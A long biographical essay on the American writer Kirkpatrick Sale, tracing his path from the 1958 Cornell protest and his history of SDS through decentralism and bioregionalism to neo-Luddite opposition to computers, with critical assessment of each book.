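# Kirkpatrick Sale: from journalist and historian of SDS to neo-Luddite writer

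## Education, journalism and the history of SDS, 1937 to 1975

Kirkpatrick Sale (born June 27, 1937) is an American writer who first became widely known in 1973 for *SDS*, a history of Students for a Democratic Society, the main American radical student organization of the 1960s. Since the 1990s he has been better known as an opponent of computers. His interest in SDS and his opposition to computers are connected by decentralism, the view that power and production should lie with small, local units rather than large states and firms. Sale admired the early SDS for wanting people to run their own affairs, and he came to think that large-scale technology took that control away from them. He became a neo-Luddite, a present-day critic who judges technologies by their social and ecological effects and would resist the harmful ones. Utne Reader's *Kirkpatrick Sale* (1995) listed both SDS and neo-Luddism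 among the ideas he had helped to spread.

### Ithaca and the Cornell protest

Sale grew up in Ithaca, New York, where his father taught English at Cornell University and, according to Newton's *Sale, Kirkpatrick (1937 – )*, was known as a campus rebel. After a year at Swarthmore College, Sale transferred to Cornell in 1955. He majored in history, edited the student newspaper, the Cornell Daily Sun, and graduated in 1958.

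Cornell in those years still acted *in loco parentis*, in the place of a parent, and its president, Deane Malott, took the role seriously. According to Altschuler and Kramnick's *Campus Confrontation, 1958*, the trustees took student discipline away from the faculty in 1955 and gave it to Malott. By the end of 1957, his committee had set the exact hours of a weekend night when men and women could not be in the same house at a party. In May 1958, the committee was considering a ban on unchaperoned parties in off-campus apartments. Its chair, Theresa Humphreyville, thought such parties were "conducive to petting and intercourse."

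Sale had already complained in the Sun about student apathy, and on May 13 he called in print for organized resistance. Ten days later he spoke to about 1,000 students. Leubsdorf (2005), a member of the new staff that had just taken over the paper from Sale, recalled in *Backspace* that Sale told them the issue was the administration's whole pattern of restrictions, not only the apartments. That night 3,000 people gathered outside a women's residence and burned Malott in effigy. Some of them then marched to the president's house and threw eggs and stones. Altschuler and Kramnick report that Sale tried to talk the crowd out of the march and did not join it.

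The dean of men suspended him anyway, along with three others, including his roommate Richard Fariña, who later used the affair in a novel. The Harvard Crimson's *Egg Hits Dean in Cornell Riot* reported that one of the four was the son of the English department's chairman. A student board met overnight and reduced the penalty for Sale and Fariña to "parole," a period of supervision. The trustees upheld this by 18 votes to 7 but barred Sale from further study at Cornell without special approval.

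The university relaxed its rules within a year. Leubsdorf thinks the protest did good on balance, but that the university was probably already changing course, since the official behind the restrictions had a new job lined up elsewhere and a more liberal man was about to replace him. Harry Petchesky, a student council officer the following year, complained in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Correspondence* that the organizers had placed supporters where they could drown out anyone who suggested negotiating. On the same page, Ruth Macklin, who became a bioethicist, traced her career of questioning authority back to that week.

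In a full-page graduation editorial, Sale described an administration "far too impressed with efficiency" and too much like big business, on a campus where students no longer got to think alongside their professors. He blamed the president and the fraternities. The complaints may sound like his later writing, but he did not attribute the problems to the university's size or mention machines.

### "Minstrel Island"

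That same spring, Sale was writing a musical, "Minstrel Island," with Thomas Pynchon, a Cornell friend who later became a celebrated novelist. They never finished it, and nobody has produced it. The Harry Ransom Center at the University of Texas holds the surviving folder of notes and drafts. According to the center's newsletter, which Pynchonoid's *Deep in the heart of Texas* (2002) reproduced, the musical is set in 1998, when IBM dominates the world and musicians, sailmakers and prostitutes are outcasts who have yet to receive their roles in the new order. IBM wants to build a computer on the island where they live. One of the outcasts, whom the drafts call Hero, falls in love with a woman from the company.

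The newsletter connects the musical with Sale's later writing on technology, but it did so in 2002, with the benefit of hindsight. Rolls (2016), in *Thomas Pynchon & Kirkpatrick Sale*, compared the handwritten and typed pages to work out who wrote what, and found some reason for caution about that connection. Pynchon's draft contains the play's most quotable protest, Hero's plea for one place without "that idiot damn machine staring at us," as well as the computer's comic name, MUFFET. But Rolls thinks that the two friends settled the content of the scenes together and that Sale drafted his version first, so the plot probably belongs to both. Rolls finds Sale's pages distinctive for their social commentary. Sale drew types that an audience would recognize, such as the modern businesswoman and the Madison Avenue fraternity boy, so that people in 1958 could see their own faults in the world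 of 1998.

The manuscript is decent evidence that Sale at twenty disliked corporate conformity and thought a computer was a good symbol of it. It is much weaker evidence that he had a settled view about technology. Hero does not want to smash anything, and he tells the IBM woman that his people do not start revolutions and ask only to be left alone.

### Journalism and Ghana

Sale's jobs over the next ten years, listed in the encyclopedia entry *Sale, Kirkpatrick 1937-*, had little to do with machines. He was associate editor of The New Leader, a left-wing magazine in New York, from 1959 to 1961, and then a foreign correspondent for the San Francisco Chronicle and the Chicago Tribune until 1962. From 1963 to 1965 he lectured in history at the University of Ghana. He then returned to New York, where he was an editor at The New York Times Magazine until 1968, and he has been an author and lecturer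 since. Newton writes that Sale went to Africa because he believed the continent would become the center of world attention. His first book, *The Land and People of Ghana* (1963), came out of his time there, though some biographical sketches, including Newton's, call *SDS* his first.

### "SDS"

Sale is also often mistaken for a founder of SDS. Altschuler and Kramnick call him one in their history of Cornell, as do various web biographies, but Sale (1973) writes in the introduction to *SDS*, "I was never a part of SDS." The dates support him. When the organization took its name in January 1960, he had been out of college for a year and a half and was working at The New Leader, and by his own account he spent much of the decade abroad or inside mainstream institutions. The confusion is understandable, since he had led a student revolt before SDS existed. *SDS* lists the 1958 Cornell demonstration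 among the first signs of a student movement, though Sale does not mention there that he led it.

Sale spent more than three years researching his history of SDS. His main source was the organization's archive in Madison, Wisconsin, which he describes in the book's *Bibliography* as a jumble in more than seventy-five boxes. He also taped interviews with former members, traveled to campuses and read nearly 200 issues of the SDS newspaper, New Left Notes. He used congressional investigators' reports too, but warned readers that they were often very inaccurate.

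Sale begins his explanation of SDS's growth with conditions outside the organization. By 1960, he argues, American institutions were working badly and many people had stopped believing in them. Young people were more numerous than ever, with more money and a stronger sense of themselves as a separate group. Universities had become essential to government and industry, and their enrollment grew from 3.8 million to 7.9 million during the 1960s, which gave students leverage they had never had before.

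In early 1960 SDS had at most a few hundred members, three chapters and a budget of no more than $3,500 a year. On February 1, four black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and sit-ins spread across the South. SDS happened to have a conference on civil rights in the North planned for that May, and civil rights became its first cause. Two years later it issued the Port Huron Statement, a manifesto whose central idea was participatory democracy, in which people share directly in the decisions that govern their lives. Members went to live and organize in poor neighborhoods in a dozen cities. The Vietnam War and the draft then turned SDS from a small group into a national one. In the chapter *Summer 1965*, Sale describes that year's recruits as quicker than the founders to give up on labor unions, liberals and the Democratic Party.

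Sale divides the story into four periods: reorganization (1960–62), reform (1962–65), resistance (1965–68) and revolution (1968–70). SDS fell apart in the last period, and his account of why is probably the best part of the book. Progressive Labor, a disciplined Maoist party, had been winning support inside SDS with the doctrine that only blue-collar workers could bring real change. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2017) contrasts Progressive Labor's businesslike politics with the general aimlessness of SDS. The national leaders fought back with their own revolutionary theory, full of talk about armed struggle and disciplined cadres, and some of them now attacked participatory democracy itself.

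Ordinary students stopped listening to SDS. By Sale's estimate, fewer than one in ten of the protests that demanded major changes in the spring of 1969 succeeded. He cites a survey of 232 campuses that found SDS and similar radical groups had taken part in only 28 percent of protests. The organization split that summer. On March 6, 1970, three members of its Weatherman faction died when a bomb being built in the basement of a Greenwich Village townhouse exploded. Sale opens the book with the explosion.

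Reviewers mostly admired the book. Autonomedia, which republished it in 2023, quotes a New York Times verdict that it "easily qualifies as the definitive work," and Fifth Estate's *When Students Took On the Government* (2023) called it exhaustive and daunting. Bill Evers, a libertarian reviewer in Reason's *Recent Books on the New Left*, thought Sale had told the story of the national leadership brilliantly but had not analyzed one of the factions in the final split. George Lipsitz (1973) warned former members that how well the book covered their own time in SDS would depend on where they had been, as one would expect of a history that relies so heavily on the papers of a national office. Sale presents SDS as the "catalyst, vanguard, and personification" of the decade. Robbins, Kohak and colleagues, in *Reviews* in the democratic-socialist quarterly Dissent, agreed that it was a catalyst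 but denied that it was ever central.

Evers also objected that Sale treats the leaders' turn to Marxism in 1967 as a gradual evolution. Evers thought it was a clean break with an SDS that had been libertarian at heart. Fifty years after his book, Sale seemed to have moved toward Evers's view. In CounterPunch's *SDS Redux…No, the BOOK* (2023), he wrote that the SDS of the Port Huron years would have rejected both campus Marxism and the democratic socialism of Bernie Sanders, which he called "Big Mother government enlargement." Yet in 1973 he had credited the group with making socialism a possible alternative for many Americans. Evers himself thought that the earliest leaders never entirely gave up the social-democratic views of their parent organization. In 2023 Sale seems to have been remembering SDS as a decentralist, and the 1973 book is the better guide to what he thought at the time.

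Still, some of Sale's decentralism was already present in his 1973 history of SDS. He lists giant federal bureaucracies, remote government and cities too crowded to cope among the causes of the revolt, and he clearly regrets the leaders' contempt for participatory democracy. Newton quotes him as later saying that working on the book "radicalized me in a way beyond where I'd been."

### "Power Shift"

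For his next book, *Power Shift* (1975), Sale borrowed an idea from Carl Oglesby, a former president of SDS. Oglesby had argued since the late 1960s that two elites were fighting for control of the country: "Yankees," with old money and Wall Street behind them, and "Cowboys," with newer fortunes from the South and West. Sale recast this as a struggle between regions. He claimed that since the Second World War, people, money and political power had moved from the Northeast to a "Southern Rim" that ran from North Carolina to California, roughly everything below the 37th parallel. Six industries drove the change: oil and gas, large-scale farming, military contracting, advanced technology, tourism, and construction and real estate. The Republican strategist Kevin Phillips had described a similar shift in 1969 and welcomed it, but Sale thought it was a disaster and blamed the Rim's "cowboy" culture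 for racism, repression and much of the corruption in Washington.

The reviewer for the Virginia Quarterly Review was scathing, and complained that Sale's map puts Ohio and Wisconsin in the Northeast and leaves Virginia out of the South. A more damaging criticism was that Sale let nothing count against his thesis, because he could find a way to assign any villain to the Rim. When Jeb Magruder, a Nixon aide with a Northeastern background, went wrong, Sale blamed his marriage to a Californian and his years in California. Robert Welch of the far-right John Birch Society lived in Massachusetts, but Sale counted him as a Southerner because he grew up in North Carolina.

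In *Oglesby & Sale, The Yankee and Cowboy War / Power Shift*, Fairgate liked the chapters on the six industries but thought Sale had spoiled Oglesby's idea. Oglesby asked readers to oppose both elites, while Sale offered a choice between two regions and leaned toward the Northeast, which came close to dismissing the population of the other. The historian Gaddis Smith, writing in Foreign Affairs in April 1976, was kinder on this point, calling Sale "no apologist for the old Northeast" while noting that he traced many of the nation's recent problems to the values and politicians of the Rim. Fairgate's view seems more accurate, given how the book ends. *Out on a Rim*, Lansner's review in Sale's old magazine The New Leader, describes a mildly hopeful closing section on a "Yankee Counterattack" that exposed Watergate and forced Nixon out. The hostility to the South is also surprising, since Sale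 would later work with Southern advocates of secession.

The basic claim about power has held up better than the cultural one. Every winner of a presidential election from 1964 to 2004 had built his political career in the South or in California.

*Power Shift* treats advanced technology as one of six growth industries, alongside tourism. According to reviewers, Sale objected to the region that was getting rich from it and to the politics that accompanied that wealth. His pun "moondoggle" seems to mock public money wasted on the space program, and in *SDS* he had already listed "aerospace boondoggles" among the things supporting an artificial economy. A reader in 1975 could have agreed with all of *Power Shift* and still supported an electronics industry in a state like Ohio. Sale's rejection of computers as such came later.

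## The case for small communities: "Human Scale", bioregionalism and the Schumacher Society

Sale began *Human Scale* in 1975, the year *Power Shift* came out, and published it in 1980 at 558 pages. He told Roseland (1982), in *Kirk Sale Weighs Human Scale*, that the book brought together fifteen years of dissatisfaction with both socialism and capitalism, and that his work on SDS had shown him how to organize it. Sale concluded that the participatory democracy of the Port Huron Statement could work only on a small enough scale. He called this position anarcho-communalism, meaning self-governing communities with no state above them, and admitted he had wanted to write a book about it without using the word.

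### Why size matters

The argument rests on what Sale calls the Beanstalk Principle, that everything has a size beyond which it ought not to grow. Sale (1985) later illustrated the idea with a doorknob, which is useless if nobody can get a hand around it. A government likewise fails when it is too large for its citizens to follow what it does and regularly influence it. In the second half of the Roseland interview, in RAIN (1982), Sale said that when something is even slightly too big, all its systems suffer. He said that New York, with seven million people, had "no democracy at all."

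Sale then blames excessive size for most of modern society's troubles. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Book Review*, he reasons that crises have never been so acute because nations, corporations, banks and governments have never been so large. If he is right, reform is pointless, because a better mayor of New York would still have to govern seven million people. His remedy is to divide governments, cities, schools, farms and firms until people can run them directly. He saw no need for a federal government.

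The conclusion that follows "hence" needs more support, because wealth, population and life expectancy grew over the same period, and a crisis might have any number of causes that grew along with them. An Amazon reviewer, whose critique appears in *Descriptions of books by Kirkpatrick Sale*, complained that Sale describes a smaller world without asking how things got big. That question matters for the remedy because if a town joined a larger state because it could not defend itself alone, dividing the state would bring the old problem back.

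Sale offers historical evidence that people can manage without a state. When central governments collapsed, as in Paris in 1871 and Hungary in 1956, local councils quickly took over much of their work, though he admits that most did not last long. For his favorite example, eighteenth-century Massachusetts, he relies on the historian Michael Zuckerman. Town meetings there normally aimed for unanimity, and constables could enforce only what nearly everyone already accepted. In an average year, only one of the 200 towns had a quarrel serious enough to take to the legislature in Boston. These were small places, though, with a shared religion and the British Empire to defend them, and Sale acknowledges that their meetings excluded women.

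### The figure of 500

Sale proposes three sizes of settlement. The smallest is a neighborhood of 400 to 1,000 people, ideally about 500, where most residents know one another by sight. Several neighborhoods make up a "polis" (Greek for "city-state") of 5,000 to 10,000 people. The largest is a city of no more than 50,000 to 100,000.

The case for the polis is practical. The planner Clarence Perry calculated that about 5,000 people could support an elementary school and local shops, all within walking distance. Leopold Kohr, an economist Sale greatly admired, thought that a baker or a shoemaker needed 4,000 to 5,000 potential customers, and that a self-governing society needed 7,000 to 12,000 people so that it could spare some of them for law and politics. These estimates at least come with reasons, but they depend on which services people want, since a town of 5,000 can support a baker but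 not a heart surgeon.

For the neighborhood, Sale collected numbers from many fields. The Schumacher Center reprints them in *Excerpts on Decentralism by Kirkpatrick Sale*, from the lightly revised 2017 edition. The main ones are:

| What the researcher or planner measured | People |
|---|---|
| Australian Aboriginal tribes sharing a dialect (Joseph Birdsell) | about 500 |
| Population in which a man could find a mate (Martin Wobst) | about 475 |
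| Upper limits of communes, from the Hutterites to Harmony | 150 to 800 |
| Acquaintances on a first-name basis (George Murdock) | 800 to 1,200 |
| Pupils whom a school principal can know by name | 500 |

Sale adds a calculation based on eyesight. A person can tell that a distant figure is human from up to about 1,000 feet away. A square settlement 1,000 feet on a side covers about 23 acres, and at 15 to 40 people per acre it would hold between 345 and 920 people. Sale wonders whether this could be a coincidence, but the result follows mostly from the densities he chose. At 5 people per acre, as in a spread-out suburb, the same square would hold 115 people, and at 110 per acre, roughly the density of Manhattan, it would hold more than 2,500.

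Birdsell's finding is the most impressive. The tribes stayed close to 500 people whether they lived with 4 inches of rain a year or 160, so food supply does not easily explain the number. But members of a dialect tribe spent most of their time in scattered bands of a few dozen, not together in a village, so the figure is better evidence of how many people shared a language than of how many could govern themselves together. The other figures measure different things again and vary by a factor of eight.

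Planners had also settled on similar numbers. The design rule "Identifiable Neighborhood" in *A Pattern Language* (1977), by Christopher Alexander and colleagues, recommended neighborhoods of no more than 400 or 500 people. This support is not entirely independent, however, because Sale cites Alexander elsewhere in *Human Scale* and planners read one another.

All this makes it plausible that people lose track of their neighbors somewhere in the hundreds, and that rules and police then have to do what familiarity did before. It does not establish a general law about institutions. Sale would have needed to compare schools, hospitals or governments of different sizes doing the same job, and to find that performance fell beyond some point. He calls his numbers "only suggestive," which seems right, but that is not enough to support the Beanstalk Principle.

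*Human Scale Revisited* (2017) made the problem worse. Sale added the work of Robin Dunbar, a British evolutionary psychologist who estimated from the brain sizes of primates that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships. Sale replied that 150 describes only a social network, and that a community with a political life needs more than three times as many people. Yet his own examples of the number include whole communities, such as the average English village in 1086 and the Hutterite and Amish villages that split when they grow beyond it. Sale seems to have explained away evidence that didn't fit his argument, much as he had assigned villains who didn't fit to the Southern Rim in *Power Shift*.

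Sale otherwise left the argument alone in the revision and updated the examples. He cited Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) on the decline of clubs and civic groups, and the New Urbanists, architects who had built walkable neighborhoods across the country. He took Donald Trump's anti-establishment support in 2016 as a sign that Jefferson's localism was still alive. He also pointed to the growth of the United Nations from 51 members to 193. That is good evidence that empires break up, but not that people are returning to the small communities Sale favored. Even Estonia, the least populous of the fifteen countries that emerged from the Soviet Union, has more than a million people.

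### Tools that people can control

*Human Scale* belongs to the appropriate-technology movement of the 1970s, which promoted small, cheap and locally controlled tools. The movement's best-known thinker was the economist E. F. Schumacher, author of *Small Is Beautiful* (1973). Sale shared the movement's optimism about some technologies. When RAIN asked what made a solar collector more human scale than a nuclear reactor, he replied that a human could control it. According to the Amazon reviewer, he also endorsed photovoltaic cells, although they were still inefficient. Sale preferred to reduce the need for transport. In a passage quoted in *Cities Are Meant to Stop Traffic*, he argued that cities exist to stop traffic, since merchants, innkeepers and factory owners set up where journeys end.

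The same reviewer reasonably asked why a personal computer isn't human scale if a solar cell is. One person can own a computer and switch it off. Sale had answered in 1982 with a different test. He told RAIN that computers came from "a rapacious capitalist system" and that a technology always expresses the values of the system that created it, so nobody could use computers neutrally. But solar cells also do badly on that test. Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone monopoly, made the first practical one in 1954, and an important early customer was the space program that Sale had mocked as a "moondoggle."

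He was therefore rejecting computers thirteen years before his book on the Luddites, for reasons that had little to do with size, though he still approved of solar power. By the time Kupfer (1996) interviewed him for *Rebel Against the Future*, he had given up hope in appropriate technology.

### The Schumacher Society and the Greens

Schumacher died in 1977, and in 1980 his American admirers started the E. F. Schumacher Society, now the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, in western Massachusetts. Accounts of Sale's role differ. In a 2007 essay, he named himself a co-founder with Bob Swann, John McClaughry and David Ehrenfeld. The Center's history, *Small is Beautiful*, credits those three and the publisher Ian Baldwin but leaves Sale out. The biographical note to his *Excerpts* calls him "a founder and officer" without giving a title or dates.

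Sale was certainly on the board of trustees by 1983, when he told an audience that "we" had chosen the theme of that year's lectures. *The E. F. Schumacher Society* (2009) also calls him a board member when it quotes him on the personal library that Schumacher's widow gave to the Society in 1995. Swann ran the organization. Baldwin later founded Chelsea Green, which published *Human Scale Revisited*.

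The theme in 1983 was bioregionalism, the proposal to organize society within natural regions. Sale spoke alongside Jane Jacobs, the writer on cities, and his lecture, *Mother of All*, laid the groundwork for his next book. He also hosted *Human Scale* (1983) on the New York radio station WBAI, where he interviewed Rudolf Bahro of the West German Greens that September. Chepesiuk, who interviewed Sale for The Sun in the 1990s, calls him a cofounder of the New York Green Party.

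### "Dwellers in the Land"

In *Early Bioregionalism*, Aberley traces the American bioregional movement to the San Francisco counterculture of the 1960s. Sale, who did not originate the idea, tried to explain it to people outside the movement in *Dwellers in the Land* (1985). He also used the book to say where the borders of the smaller units should go, which he had left open in *Human Scale*.

Sale thought borders should follow nature. A bioregion is an area that differs from its neighbors in its plants, animals, water, climate, soils and landforms, and in the human cultures that these have shaped. In a 1983 lecture in South Hadley, Massachusetts, Sale divided bioregions into three levels. The largest, the ecoregion, covers several hundred thousand square miles, and North America has forty or fifty of them. Each ecoregion contains georegions, such as a river basin or a mountain range, which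 in turn contain vitaregions of perhaps several thousand square miles. His audience was in the ecoregion of the northeastern hardwood forest, the georegion of the Connecticut River basin, and the vitaregion formed by the broad stretch of the valley where farmers grew tobacco and potatoes. He would let the inhabitants decide the exact borders.

The economy of a bioregion would aim for stability instead of growth. People would conserve and recycle, heat their homes with wood or draw power from wind depending on what the place offered, and eat what the land could grow. The region would supply everything they needed, including luxuries. Sale based this on the claim that nature does not trade and that it tends toward a "climax," a long-lasting balanced state. Many ecologists were already abandoning that view for one in which fire, storms and disease keep disturbing the balance, so it was a weak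 basis for an economy.

In Sale's vision, government would begin with the neighborhood or small town, and towns would cooperate across a vitaregion without any of them ruling the others. Modest cities would exchange goods and culture with the surrounding countryside, and when a city reached its limit, people would start another. Sale contrasted this with an industrial society that exploits nature, centralizes power, rewards competition and drains the countryside to feed huge cities.

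Sale traced industrial society back to the scientific revolution, which he thought had taught Europeans to see the earth as a machine they could master. He granted that science had brought real benefits, such as hygiene and electricity. Tracing the problem to the wish to master nature was a significant change from his reasoning about the solar collector, which treated a machine's size as the problem and a smaller machine as the solution. A small machine can be just as bad if the trouble is the wish to master nature.

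Sale stressed the continuity with his earlier work. In Cascadia Underground's *Kirkpatrick Sale New Catalyst interview* (1987), he called bioregionalism a kind of outgrowth of what SDS had been looking for, and added, "We've grown up!" He hoped it would unite left and right, the commune member with the hunter from the National Rifle Association. But the review in Chronicles, a magazine of the traditionalist right, said that the book's agenda was the destruction of Western Christian civilization.

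### Problems that cross borders

Sale accepted that some bioregions would choose oligarchy or theocracy, which leaves open how their minorities would fare. He thought that people in a small region would see the consequences of their actions, and that any evil would do no irreparable damage beyond its borders. He also told RAIN that anyone unhappy with a community should be free to move to another. This fits badly with an article of his, described in Utne's *There's No Place Like Home*, that blamed Americans' disregard of the land on their habit of moving.

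Environmental damage often crosses borders, and bioregionalism has an advantage over present political borders in dealing with it. If a whole river basin governs itself, the people upstream and downstream have to deal with one another. But Sale wanted power to move gradually to smaller areas, and the smaller the areas, the more often one region's sewage would end up in another's drinking water. His example divides the Connecticut River among several vitaregions.

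When RAIN put a version of this problem to him, Sale answered with the plot of a novel he had just written, which seems never to have appeared in print. It is set in 2050. One community threatens war because it wants access to a river, and another downstream depends on a dam. Thirteen communities have formed an alliance to settle such disputes, but in the end the hero has to prevent the war. A bitter war has already broken out in Southern California because the Los Angeles region can support 200,000 to 300,000 people, not eight million. An alliance is a sensible answer, but to protect the downstream town reliably it would need the power to make its members obey, and with that power it would have begun to look like a government.

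According to the Amazon reviewer, the reply to worries about invasion was that small, stable villages would have nothing worth stealing. In *Human Scale Revisited*, Sale lists the Falkland Islands among the tiny places that "survive quite nicely." Argentina invaded the islands in 1982, and Britain sent a naval task force to take them back.

Walter Truett Anderson attacked the whole outlook in Mother Jones in 1996. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Taking the Measure of Deep Ecology*, he argued that the world was becoming more crowded, urban and technological, and that a dream of people staying put in their bioregions was almost irrelevant to most valuable environmental work. He argued that this work needed technology, such as the sophisticated equipment required to detect the hole in the ozone layer and biotechnology that could produce microbes to clean polluted water.

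Sale had answered the point about trends in 1983. He expected the industrial system to break down, in which case its current direction would tell us little about the future, and he thought that separatist movements in Europe and elsewhere showed the opposite trend. He could also fairly say that industry had caused the damage to the ozone layer. Anderson's example supports advanced technology less than it seems to, since the British scientists who reported the ozone hole in 1985 used a type of instrument designed in the 1920s.

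It is a much better argument for large-scale government. Those scientists worked at a state-funded station in Antarctica, and governments dealt with the problem through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that restricted the responsible chemicals worldwide. A bioregion that gave up those chemicals would have been no safer if others had kept making them. Sale's assurance that harm would stay within regional limits does not cover this case or climate change.

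Critics have also questioned whether small places are better for the environment. Hemenway, who writes about ecological design, cites a writer who used seven times as much electricity in rural Connecticut as he had in Manhattan. Hemenway adds that a city like New York is possible only while oil is cheap. The electricity comparison counts against scattered country houses more than against Sale's neighborhoods, which at 15 to 40 people per acre would be fairly dense. But it suggests that density matters as well as size, and a small town can easily be too spread out.

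According to *bioregionalism primer* (2017), some critics also found Sale's version too deterministic, as if the landscape dictated how people should live. By then the word "bioregionalism" had become less common, although environmental activists routinely talked about watersheds and local food. The Schumacher Center still uses the word. In November 2025, two founders of a project to finance bioregional economies gave the Center's annual lecture, *The Promise of Bioregional Economies* (2025), and the Center introduced the event with selections from Sale's 1983 lecture.

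## How Sale came to reject computers and industrial civilization

In *Dwellers in the Land*, Sale blamed the scientific revolution for teaching Europeans to master nature. In his next book, *The Conquest of Paradise*, he blamed European civilization as a whole and took Christopher Columbus as its representative. The book came out in 1990, two years before the 500th anniversary of Columbus's first voyage.

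### "The Conquest of Paradise"

Sale portrays Columbus as a man with no real ties to family or place, greedy for wealth and status, and intent on conquest from the start. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *The Conquest of Paradise*, he credits Columbus with the birth of both American slavery and European colonialism. He calls Jamestown, the first lasting English colony in America, "the second successful invasion." Sale infers that nature did not interest Columbus, because he wrote little about the plants and animals he saw. In his view, Columbus was typical of Europeans, who had been wearing out their own land for several thousand years and who built a fortress when they met people who might have taught them to live differently.

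The historian William McNeill, reviewing the book in The New York Times, called it unhistorical, objecting that Sale selected from a cloudy record whatever suited his twentieth-century purposes. He thought that Columbus's admirers and detractors both produced caricatures. The New York Review of Books similarly observed that Sale treats slippery evidence about Columbus as a sign that Columbus had something to hide.

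*1492 and All That*, a review in the conservative religious journal First Things, was hostile throughout but made a good point about Sale's method. Sale compares the worst of Europe with small, isolated Indian societies and leaves out the Aztecs, who sacrificed captives to their gods. Sale admits that even the peaceful Taíno, whom Columbus met first, had displaced an earlier people. He also exaggerates when he claims that the Americas were almost free of serious disease before 1492. Researchers have found DNA from tuberculosis bacteria in a Peruvian mummy about a thousand years old.

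None of this excuses Columbus, who wrote in his journal within days of landing that fifty men could subdue the islanders, and who shipped about 500 captives to Spain in 1495. But Sale wanted to show that a whole civilization was sick. McNeill's objection is serious because one governor's cruelty is little evidence of how Europeans in general regarded nature. The book was still influential. The New York Review of Books judged that later publications could not erase the tone Sale had set for the anniversary.

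### Three accounts of the change

Sale described his path from Columbus to the Luddites on at least three occasions. In 1996 he told Kupfer that it was a simple deduction. Once he had decided that the industrial system was the problem, he went back to the Industrial Revolution and asked whether anybody had objected. In *Apostle of Catastrophe*, he told Turner (2007) that he had always opposed governments but did not come to his analysis of "this civilization as a whole" until he wrote about Columbus. In *2020*, a 2019 essay for CounterPunch, he remembered finishing his second round of speeches on Columbus in the fall of 1992 and then starting a book on a subject that had "long fascinated" him.

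These accounts are compatible, though the one from 2007 makes the break look sharper than it was. Sale had rejected computers eight years before the Columbus book, and the wish to master nature five years before it. His criticism became broader with Columbus. By 2007 he held that Western civilization rested on four corrupting foundations, which were humanism, capitalism, "scientism" and militarism. By humanism he meant the belief that humans may dominate the rest of nature.

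He had also lost faith in two possible remedies, appropriate technology and mainstream environmentalism. Supporters of appropriate technology, he told Kupfer, had wrongly believed "that technology was the answer." He thought mainstream environmentalism, whose history he had published in 1993, had reached a dead end because even if lobbyists stopped a dam, the corporation could always build it later. If neither remedy would work, opponents of industrial society could still refuse to cooperate with it, and the Luddites were the obvious precedent.

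### "Rebels Against the Future"

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1813 in the name of an imaginary leader, General Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire, stocking knitters wrecked the frames of employers who cut their pay or made shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked the machines that were replacing them. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of Sale's book, put the damage at about £100,000 over fifteen months. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government crushed the revolt. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* points out that the Luddites had no national organization and left no movement or creed.

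Sale wanted to defend the Luddites, which he said had "almost never been done before." He overlooked E. P. Thompson, who had defended them at length in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), one of the most widely read works of social history. Sale also wasn't the first to revive the name. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning had published a neo-Luddite manifesto in Utne Reader in 1990. Sale contributed a popular history of the revolt that was also an argument about computers.

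Sale took his main principle from an 1812 Luddite letter demanding that Parliament put down all machinery "hurtful to commonality," meaning harmful to the common good. In an interview for the June 1995 issue of Wired, he told Kevin Kelly, the magazine's executive editor, that the Luddites did not oppose machinery as such. They worked with fairly complicated machines in their own cottages, and their predecessors had readily adopted the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once.

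The history of the jenny is more complicated than that, but it supports his argument. A crowd destroyed the inventor's jennies in 1768. But when rioters attacked spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, they reportedly spared jennies with about twenty spindles, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed larger ones or cut them down to that size. They judged machines by their scale, much as Sale had done in 1980.

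Sale thought that computers and automation were bringing about a second Industrial Revolution (historians usually use that name for the age of steel and electricity). He told Chepesiuk that in this revolution, as in the first, people let technology make their decisions. In his view, engineers build whatever they can build and someone can sell, and everyone else has to adapt. His example was cruise control. When a car salesman offered it to a friend of his for an extra $300, the friend replied that he had been using his right foot for forty years without a problem.

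That example is too easy. Chepesiuk raised a harder one, the people who are alive because of modern medicine. Sale replied that medical advances had been a disaster from an ecological point of view, because keeping more people in rich countries alive for longer used up more of the planet. Few readers will accept that argument. It also makes it hard to justify the preventive clinic he recommended to Chepesiuk as an alternative to a CAT scanner, since a good clinic would keep people alive too.

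He is more persuasive about who should decide. Gorman (1995), reviewing the book for the Industrial Worker, a union newspaper, thought the title slightly wrong because the Luddites were rebels against *a* future, one they had never voted for. Sale himself wrote of a future "being assigned to them." A cropper could reasonably object to losing his trade without any say, even if the machines would make cloth cheaper for everyone else.

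### The price of industry

Reason's *Man Vs. Machine* replied that Western living standards are immeasurably higher than at any time in the past, mostly because of human ingenuity in controlling nature. Sale did not deny the prosperity. In a passage from the book that he reprinted in his 2019 essay, he argued that the price in social decay and environmental destruction was "unbearably high," and that societies and ecosystems could withstand it for only a few more decades.

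The gains from industrialization were certainly slow to reach the people it hurt. British wages rose much more slowly than output per worker until about 1840, when most of the Luddites were old or dead. But Sale also claimed that industrialization could not go on, and his arithmetic on this point was poor. He told Kupfer that North Americans, 5 percent of the world's population, used 35 to 40 percent of its resources, so that if 15 percent of humanity lived the same way they would need 120 percent, "which means global destruction and we all die." The 40 percent, though, is a share of what people were using each year, not of everything there was to use, and total use can grow and has grown.

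He also predicted that the air would become unbreathable worldwide if even half a billion Chinese people drove cars. China now has about half a billion licensed drivers, and the air in its big cities is cleaner than it was in 2013. Sale's worry about global warming has held up much better.

### Computers

In the Wired interview, Sale objected to computers on two moral grounds. He said they let "the large forces of our civilization" make money and produce things more quickly and efficiently, and that those forces, as they use computers, destroy nature faster than ever. He granted that computers might make an individual's life easier, but said that ease and speed were industrial virtues and might not count as such in another morality.

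Both charges are about efficiency, so they apply to anything that helps a harmful business work faster, including the telephone, the filing cabinet and the typewriter on which Sale wrote his books. They also depend on how the computer is used, since the same machine that helps a timber company plan its logging can help a biologist track the effects. Sale needed another reason to think the harmful uses would always outweigh the others. His best candidate was that whoever controlled the computers would control information, and "control of information is control of power," as he wrote in a passage that Elon University preserves.

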